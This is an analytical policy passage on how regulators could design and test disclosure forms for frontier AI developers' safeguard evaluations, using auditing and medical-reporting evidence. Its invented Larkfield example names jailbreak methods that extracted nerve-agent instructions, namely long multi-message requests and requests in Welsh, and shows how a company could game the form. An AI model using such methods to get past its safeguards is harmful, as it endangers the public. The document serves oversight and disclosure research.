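Some right to redact is unavoidable, but a company could use it to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors keep editorial control and state whether the missing text matters to their conclusions. Readers would then at least know when something important had been removed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that some regulators could receive the full text even if the public gets a redacted version.

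These assessors are unlikely to behave like Gujarat's old auditors, who competed to sell factories cheap reports. METR's reputation depends on finding problems. But both companies chose their assessors and could presumably choose different ones next time, so an assessor may hesitate to criticize them harshly even if no one asks it to hold back.

Illinois will move closer to the Gujarat system in 2028, when large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's frontier AI law. If several firms compete for this work, a developer could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for standard contracts that prevent this shopping around. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

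Even a scrupulous auditor may miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible. The new access agreements may have improved on that practice, but nobody has shown that the agreements would expose a company determined to hide something.

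A regulator could copy parts of the Gujarat reform, though random rechecks would be less effective with so few developers. If an auditor handles 15 plants a year and each has a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that engineers recheck at least one is 96%. For an auditor with one AI developer as its only client, the chance is 20%. The regulator should therefore recheck individual answers rather than whole audits.

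Suppose a developer's report contains 30 factual answers and three of them are false. An assessor who traces three randomly chosen answers back to the original records has a 28% chance of picking at least one false answer. Tracing ten raises the chance to 72%. The developer shouldn't know in advance which answers the regulator will choose, and the assessor would need access to the records behind all 30. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, a developer could safely hide a bad result in an answer outside the agreed scope.

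## What would a better form look like, and how could it be tested?

An assessor can check only a few answers against the records, so every answer should point to a record. The form item below tries to ensure this for answers about how well a model's safeguards held up in testing. Much of it comes from *Principles for safeguard evaluation* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers should then list the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan to retest them and explain why all this is enough.

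A developer that writes its own requirement can choose an easy one, so the regulator prints it at the top of the item:

> The safeguards must stop a person without chemistry training from getting usable instructions for making a nerve agent. They fail if the model gives such a person even one usable step. The people who ran the tests should draft the answers on this form, which should cover the version of the model that the public can use today. Officials will use the answers to decide which tests to repeat.

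### One item in seven parts

| Part | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Failures | Did any safeguard fail in any test of this version? Yes, no or not tested. |
| Current state | Choose one. (a) Nobody has tried to break the safeguards. (b) Testers got past them, and at least one method still works. (c) Testers got past them, and we have changed the safeguards but not retested them. (d) Testers got past them, but every successful method failed when we retested. (e) Testers tried and none succeeded. |
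| Short text | What got through? (One box per method.) What did you change as a result, and who decided? What result would have delayed the release, and when did you settle on it? What didn't you test? |
| Number | For each kind of test, give the attempts, the failures, and the failure rate with its 95% range. Who made the attempts, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on? |
| Evidence | Attach one document, and state in a sentence what it shows and on which page. Did any other test give a worse result? |
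| Status | For each safeguard, give the date it came into use, the share of traffic on which you are piloting it, or the date for which you plan it. |
| Not applicable | You may choose this for any part if you state the fact about the model that makes the question irrelevant, and who decided. |

The short text field has the best experimental support, which comes from medicine, where published reports of clinical trials often leave out how the researchers ran them. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) gave each of 41 students the plan of a different real trial and four hours to write six parts of a methods section. Three parts, chosen at random for each student, came with a list of the facts to include and an example of good reporting, while the rest had an empty box. Coders who didn't know which parts had come with prompts then scored how complete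 each one was.

Students averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the prompts and 5.0 without. They improved most when describing the trial's design (8.1 against 2.7) and did not improve significantly on two parts that they wrote fairly well without the prompts. Their texts written with the prompts also scored higher than the published articles on the same trials, which averaged about 5.4, though the coders knew which texts were published.

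These students had nothing to hide, and working authors gained less from a similar tool. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, sent 65 authors an article template with built-in prompts and 65 others only advice on which reporting guideline to use. Among the 37 who returned a manuscript, those with the template had fully reported 57% of the required items, compared with 50% for the others. With so few manuscripts, the true effect could be anywhere from 5 percentage points worse to 18 better.

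The number field follows *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting what information a model can provide about chemical and biological weapons. Under these criteria, developers should report, among other things, a range of uncertainty, the number of times they ran the test, which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get around them.

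*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of how a score reported without context can mislead. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, but a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

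Reed and colleagues compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. None of the companies stated concretely in these reports what evidence would have changed its conclusion about its model. The text field is therefore for companies to state what result would have delayed the release.

| Part | Finding behind it | Strength for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | People say yes more often when they must answer every item, but nobody has checked the extra answers against records | Indirect |
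| Current state | Options that name the thing measured beat agree/disagree scales in surveys, and anchored scales drew some unflattering answers from AI companies | Indirect |
| Short text | Students wrote fuller reports with prompts, while working authors showed no clear gain | Strong for willing writers, a guess for reluctant ones |
| Number | Experts recommend giving the method and range, and the virology scores show what a bare figure can hide | Indirect |
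| Evidence | A reform that included random rechecks made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but nobody has tested the stated finding | Strong for checking, a guess for the wording |
| Status | Hiroshima respondents mixed plans with current practice, and more than a quarter of NeurIPS authors' claims to share code failed a check | A guess, because this shows the problem and not that the remedy works |
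| Not applicable | Conference authors chose this option nearly three times as often as a "no", which required a reason | Indirect |

### The same tests, reported twice

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, hired ten outside testers, who spent 30 hours each on its latest model. Three of them got usable instructions, two by spreading the request over a long conversation and one by writing it in Welsh. Larkfield added a filter for long conversations, and that method failed when the testers tried again, but writing in Welsh still works. Larkfield also used a program that sent 5,000 forbidden requests and got 10 harmful answers.

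| Part | Minimal answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Yes | Yes |
| Current state | (b) At least one method still works | (b) At least one method still works |
| What got through? | "Jailbreaks." | "1. A request spread over about 50 messages (two testers). 2. A request in Welsh (one tester)." |
| What changed, and who decided? | "The safety team made improvements." | "The head of safeguards approved a filter for long conversations. The chief executive decided to release the model before we had fixed the Welsh problem." |
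| What would have delayed release? | "Unacceptable results." | "Success by five or more of the ten testers. We set this limit on 2 October, before testing began." |
| What didn't you test? | "Nothing significant." | "Images, speech, and 60 of the 75 languages that the model can use." |
| Number | "5,000 attempts, 10 failures, 0.2%." | "Program: 10 of 5,000, or 0.2% (range 0.1% to 0.4%). Outside testers, 30 hours each: 3 of 10, or 30% (range 7% to 65%). All safeguards were on." |
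| Evidence | "Test report attached. It shows strong performance." | "Annex A, page 12: three of ten testers got usable instructions. No other test gave a worse result." |
| Status | "In place." | "Long-conversation filter: in use since 4 November. Welsh filter: on 5% of traffic since 20 November, planned for all traffic by 15 January." |
| Not applicable | Not used | Not used |

An official would learn even from the minimal answer that the safeguards failed and that an attack still works. Larkfield could have left out both facts if the form had only said "Describe your approach to safeguards." But the official would also think the failure rate was 0.2%, when skilled people succeeded 30% of the time.

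The good answer is unflattering. Larkfield released a model with a known weakness, and a reader might reasonably think that a limit of five testers out of ten was far too lax. The reader can judge the limit only because Larkfield stated it.

### A performative answer in every box

Now suppose Larkfield wants to look better without lying. It makes a small change to the model, calls the result version 4.1 and runs a new test. Ten employees, working in English, each spend an hour trying to get the instructions, and all of them fail.

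Larkfield can now truthfully write that no safeguard failed in any test of this version, and choose "Testers tried and none succeeded." It reports no failures in ten attempts by "experienced security staff". Under changes, it writes that its safety board met three times and reaffirmed its priorities. It names languages with fewer than 10,000 speakers, a category that excludes Welsh, as the thing it didn't test. It attaches a 90-page log with the accurate finding that no tester got usable instructions.

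A careful reader would notice that the testers were employees who spent ten hours in total, and that the box about changes describes meetings but no change. An honest range in the number field would reach up to 26%, which would reveal how weak the testing was. If officials have the previous report, they will also see that it included ten outside testers and three successes that this one leaves out.

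The regulator could close this gap by asking about every version from the past six months that used similar safeguards. Larkfield could then exploit another gap, perhaps by stopping each tester just short of a complete answer. Each fix makes the form longer, and no form can list every way to evade it.

The style of an answer is a weaker clue. Fabrizio and Kim (2019), as summarised in slides from Macquarie Business School, found that companies with unfavourable environmental news disclosed it in language that obscured it. Short answer boxes leave less room for such language, though a company can use a language model to tidy up evasive text.

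If Larkfield simply lied about the three successes, an official would need the testers or the original logs to find out.

### What the item would cost

Nobody has timed this item. If it took eight hours, including the lawyers' review, a form with 20 such items would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that. But many of those hours would come from the few people who ran the tests, often just before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers already write their model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely.

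Regulators can reduce the burden by sending the form early. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)*, researchers reporting medical trials received a customised checklist after a journal had asked them to revise their manuscripts, but it made no overall difference to how complete the revisions were. The checklist may have overwhelmed them with too many items, and it didn't explain how to meet each one. Struthers and colleagues describe an earlier pilot in which only five of the 20 authors who completed a checklist at submission added anything to their methods sections.

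If an AI developer gets the form before testing starts, the testers can record their hours as they work, which they might not otherwise do.

A regulator could also save time by using the full item only for the most dangerous capabilities and by letting developers enter shared facts once, as McCaslin and colleagues allow for details that apply to several tests. But if answering "not tested" let Larkfield skip the other parts, an overworked team would have a reason not to test, so that answer should lead to follow-up questions.

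### When companies study the scoring guide

A regulator that scores the answers has to decide whether to publish its scoring rules. CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental reports from companies, publishes its rules in full, and several would suit a risk form. According to CDP (2024), the statement "This is not relevant for our business" doesn't count as an explanation, because it doesn't give a reason. Examples need dates, and scorers normally ignore links and attachments. Text copied from another answer earns points only if it makes sense in its new place and gives the details requested.

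Companies can tailor their answers to CDP's scoring rules. The business standards company BSI advises them to start by reading the questionnaire alongside those rules, and warns that missing a single criterion can limit their score. Organisations that CDP has trained as scorers may also help companies prepare their responses, though CDP doesn't let them score a company they have helped. Neither CDP nor its scorers verify individual responses, so a company's score may rise because it cut its pollution or because it hired someone who knows the rules.

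American nursing homes show how such scores can diverge from inspectors' ratings. The government rates each home partly on an inspection and partly on the home's own reports about its care and staffing. Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system* reports that the share of homes earning five stars for self-reported quality rose from 11% in 2009 to 33% in 2013. Some homes may have improved, but researchers studying California homes found no association between the self-reported measures and inspectors' ratings in the same year or the next. They estimated that 6% to 12% of the homes they studied were probably inflating their figures.

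AI developers already have a scoring guide of this kind. For every criterion, McCaslin and colleagues set out what earns half a point and what earns a full point, and give a model answer. One model answer mentions 47 jailbreaking techniques and 240 hours of work by an internal team. A language model could easily write something similar for a company that had done none of this. McCaslin and colleagues also say they grade the reporting and not the tests, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a weak test.

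The regulator could publish the list of facts that an answer must contain, leave out sample sentences, and give credit only for facts an inspector could check. A company that studied such a guide would learn to count its attempts and record its testers' hours, which is what the regulator wants. Keeping the rules secret would be worse, because honest companies need to know what to write. There are also so few developers that their lawyers would soon work out the rules from officials' letters.

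For some questions, CDP scores only a company's best example, so that an incomplete second example doesn't count against it. That makes sense for good deeds but would be a mistake on a risk form. Applied to safeguard tests, it would let Larkfield be judged on the 0.2% without counting the 30%. Officials should look for the worst result and give credit for disclosing it.

### What the public sees

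Larkfield can't publish its good answer in full, because readers could copy the attack it describes, which is to ask in Welsh. The regulator could publish the counts and dates, and keep the methods and logs confidential until the attacks stop working. The AI Security Institute also suggests that developers publish redacted versions of their case for their safeguards. When developers withhold details of how they tested a model, McCaslin and colleagues want an independent organisation to see those details and state publicly that the work was sound.

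Readers also need to know where information is missing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information and let it publish without needing their approval. But Charnock and colleagues note in their work on embedded assessments that the published report lacks some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission. A form makes this easy to fix, since a box that reads "withheld because the attack still works" shows where the gap is.

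Charnock and colleagues also warn about exit clauses, which let developers keep unfavourable findings from the public and reveal only that a review took place. Letting developers withhold an entire item from the public version would have the same effect. The regulator should let them withhold only individual fields and require them to give a reason for each.

Officials could then measure how much the public version leaves out. When the US drug regulator turns away an incomplete application, it sends the company a letter with its reasons. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* compared those reasons with what the companies told the public, counting even a general or partial mention as disclosure. An AI regulator could similarly list the facts in each confidential answer and check how many appear in the public one.

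The public version could also make the confidential one less candid. If Larkfield's lawyers think officials may later release the text, they will probably edit every answer as if it were a press release. The regulator should decide in advance which fields it will publish, so that engineers can write freely in the others.

### Watching people fill it in

Before the regulator uses the item, a researcher could test it by watching a few people complete it, a method survey designers call cognitive interviewing. An engineer answers with the real test records at hand and describes their thinking as they go. The researcher asks what the engineer counted as a failure, where they found the number of attempts and which answers they expect a lawyer to change. The researcher should also interview the lawyer separately.

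A few interviews can be enough to find a bad question. If a tester succeeds three times and one engineer counts one failure while another counts three, the form needs to define "failure" more clearly. Recruiting even a few people may be hard, though. Struthers and colleagues hoped for 30 people in the focus groups for their template and got four. All four wanted the guidance in the body of the template rather than in footnotes, so the researchers put it there.

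Interviews won't show whether a company would answer honestly, because nobody is likely to tell a researcher how they plan to mislead a regulator.

### Scoring the answers blind

To test whether a new format gets better answers, researchers need coders to score the answers without knowing which format produced each one. Barnes and colleagues put every text in the same font and shuffled the texts. For Larkfield's answers, researchers would also need to remove the box labels, and coders might still guess the format from the order of the facts.

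Reed and colleagues tried a similar procedure on frontier developers' model reports but did not compare formats. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately and recorded their reasons, then met with a third analyst to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. The team sent its judgments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They felt that some subjective judgment was unavoidable even with a detailed scoring guide.

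Researchers should therefore publish how often the coders agreed before they talked. Suppose that two coders label 50 answers "adequate" or "inadequate" and agree on 40 of them. That sounds impressive, but if each coder calls 70% of answers adequate, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52**

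Zero would mean no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement. With a score of 0.52, the coders probably need clearer instructions.

Coders agree more easily when each judgment is small and factual. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a tool that reviewers use to mark whether a medical article completely reports each required fact. For Larkfield, a coder would mark whether the answer gives facts such as the number of testers, their hours and the languages they used.

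If the coders' list matches the form's questions, the new format will almost certainly score higher, because it prompts developers for the facts that earn points. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their experiment. The test would be fairer if officials wrote down what they need to know before seeing the new form. Researchers could also give officials each answer and ask what they would do next. If the officials would only write back for more information, the answer hasn't helped much, however many facts it contains.

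Language models can do some of the scoring. *Chitchat with AI* (2025) uses them to grade companies' written answers to CDP against a fixed set of rules, which makes sense for thousands of responses from around the world. Twelve developers with 20 answers each would produce 240, few enough for people to read. A model could still serve as an extra coder, provided the researchers check that it doesn't give answers higher scores just for polished prose.

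### Comparing the answers with the facts

To judge accuracy, researchers need a record that the company doesn't control.

In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) used hospital claims to check whether 13,179 American nursing homes had reported residents who went to hospital after a serious fall or with a severe pressure ulcer. The homes had reported 60.0% of 98,669 falls and 67.7% of 39,894 ulcers. Homes that reported fewer than half of their falls had a slightly better average quality rating than homes that reported more than 80% (3.69 stars against 3.52), so judging homes by their own reports would have favored those that reported less fully.

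Researchers could use the same measure for AI developers. Suppose outside testers tell the regulator about 20 successful attacks, and developers mention 8 of them on the old form and 14 on the new one. The reporting rate would be 40% on the old form and 70% on the new one, and this measure doesn't depend on a coder's opinion. The auditors who match the attacks to the answers shouldn't know which form a developer used.

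Checks should cover more than one kind of answer. Sanghavi and Chen compared state averages and found that where nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers. State averages can't show how a single home behaves, but they are a reason not to assume that a company that is candid about one problem will be candid about another.

### Experimenting on twelve developers

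Researchers could test the new form by randomly assigning developers to either it or the old one, but the sample would be small. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks, so recruiting all of them would put six in each group.

With groups that small, chance can easily hide a real improvement. The usual standard is that an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect being tested, which *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes as a minimum. Comparing six developers with six others meets that standard only if the true difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between developers). If developers' scores out of ten had a standard deviation of 2, the new form would have to raise them by about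 3.6 points.

Barnes and colleagues tested prompts that raised students' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations. Few changes to a form are likely to have such a large effect, and an experiment with six developers in each group would still miss it about one time in three. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 developers in each group.

They can run a much better test with the same twelve developers by giving each one both formats on different items, as Barnes and colleagues did with their students. Larkfield might answer about chemical weapons on the new form and hacking on the old one, while another developer does the reverse. They can then compare each company's answers on the new form with its own answers on the old one, so it matters less that some companies write better reports than others.

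How much this helps depends on the correlation, r, between a developer's scores in the two formats. If the scores vary equally in both, Lakens' formula for the spread of the differences simplifies to:

**spread of differences = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − r))**

When r is 0.5, the square root is 1, and a test with twelve developers can detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The last column of the table again assumes a standard deviation of 2 points.

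| Design | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Points out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers against six | 1.8 standard deviations | 3.6 |
| Twelve developers, both formats, r = 0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Twelve developers, both formats, r = 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Twelve developers, both formats, r = 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

For each item, half of the developers should get the new format and half the old, so that an easy item doesn't favour either format. This design may also be easier to defend legally, since every company gets the same mixture of old and new. Its main weakness is that a developer who has just listed its testers' hours on a new-format item may volunteer them on an old-format one. That would improve the answers to the old format and make the new format's advantage look smaller than it is.

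If the format made no difference, each of the twelve developers would be as likely to score higher on the old form as on the new one, ignoring ties. The chance that ten or more would score higher on the new form would then be about 2%.

Researchers with no power over developers could compare the 2025 and 2026 Hiroshima reports, though new laws came in between the two. Or they could recruit people who are easier to find, for example by paying 128 engineers from other companies to complete a form for Larkfield, using a made-up test log that contains the three successful attacks. Half would get the old form and half the new one, and all would earn a bonus if an official judged the company safe. The researchers would know exactly what each engineer had left out. The engineers would probably be more candid than a real developer, because losing a bonus is a much smaller worry than delaying a launch.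 But if a format failed even with them, it would hardly be worth trying on a developer.
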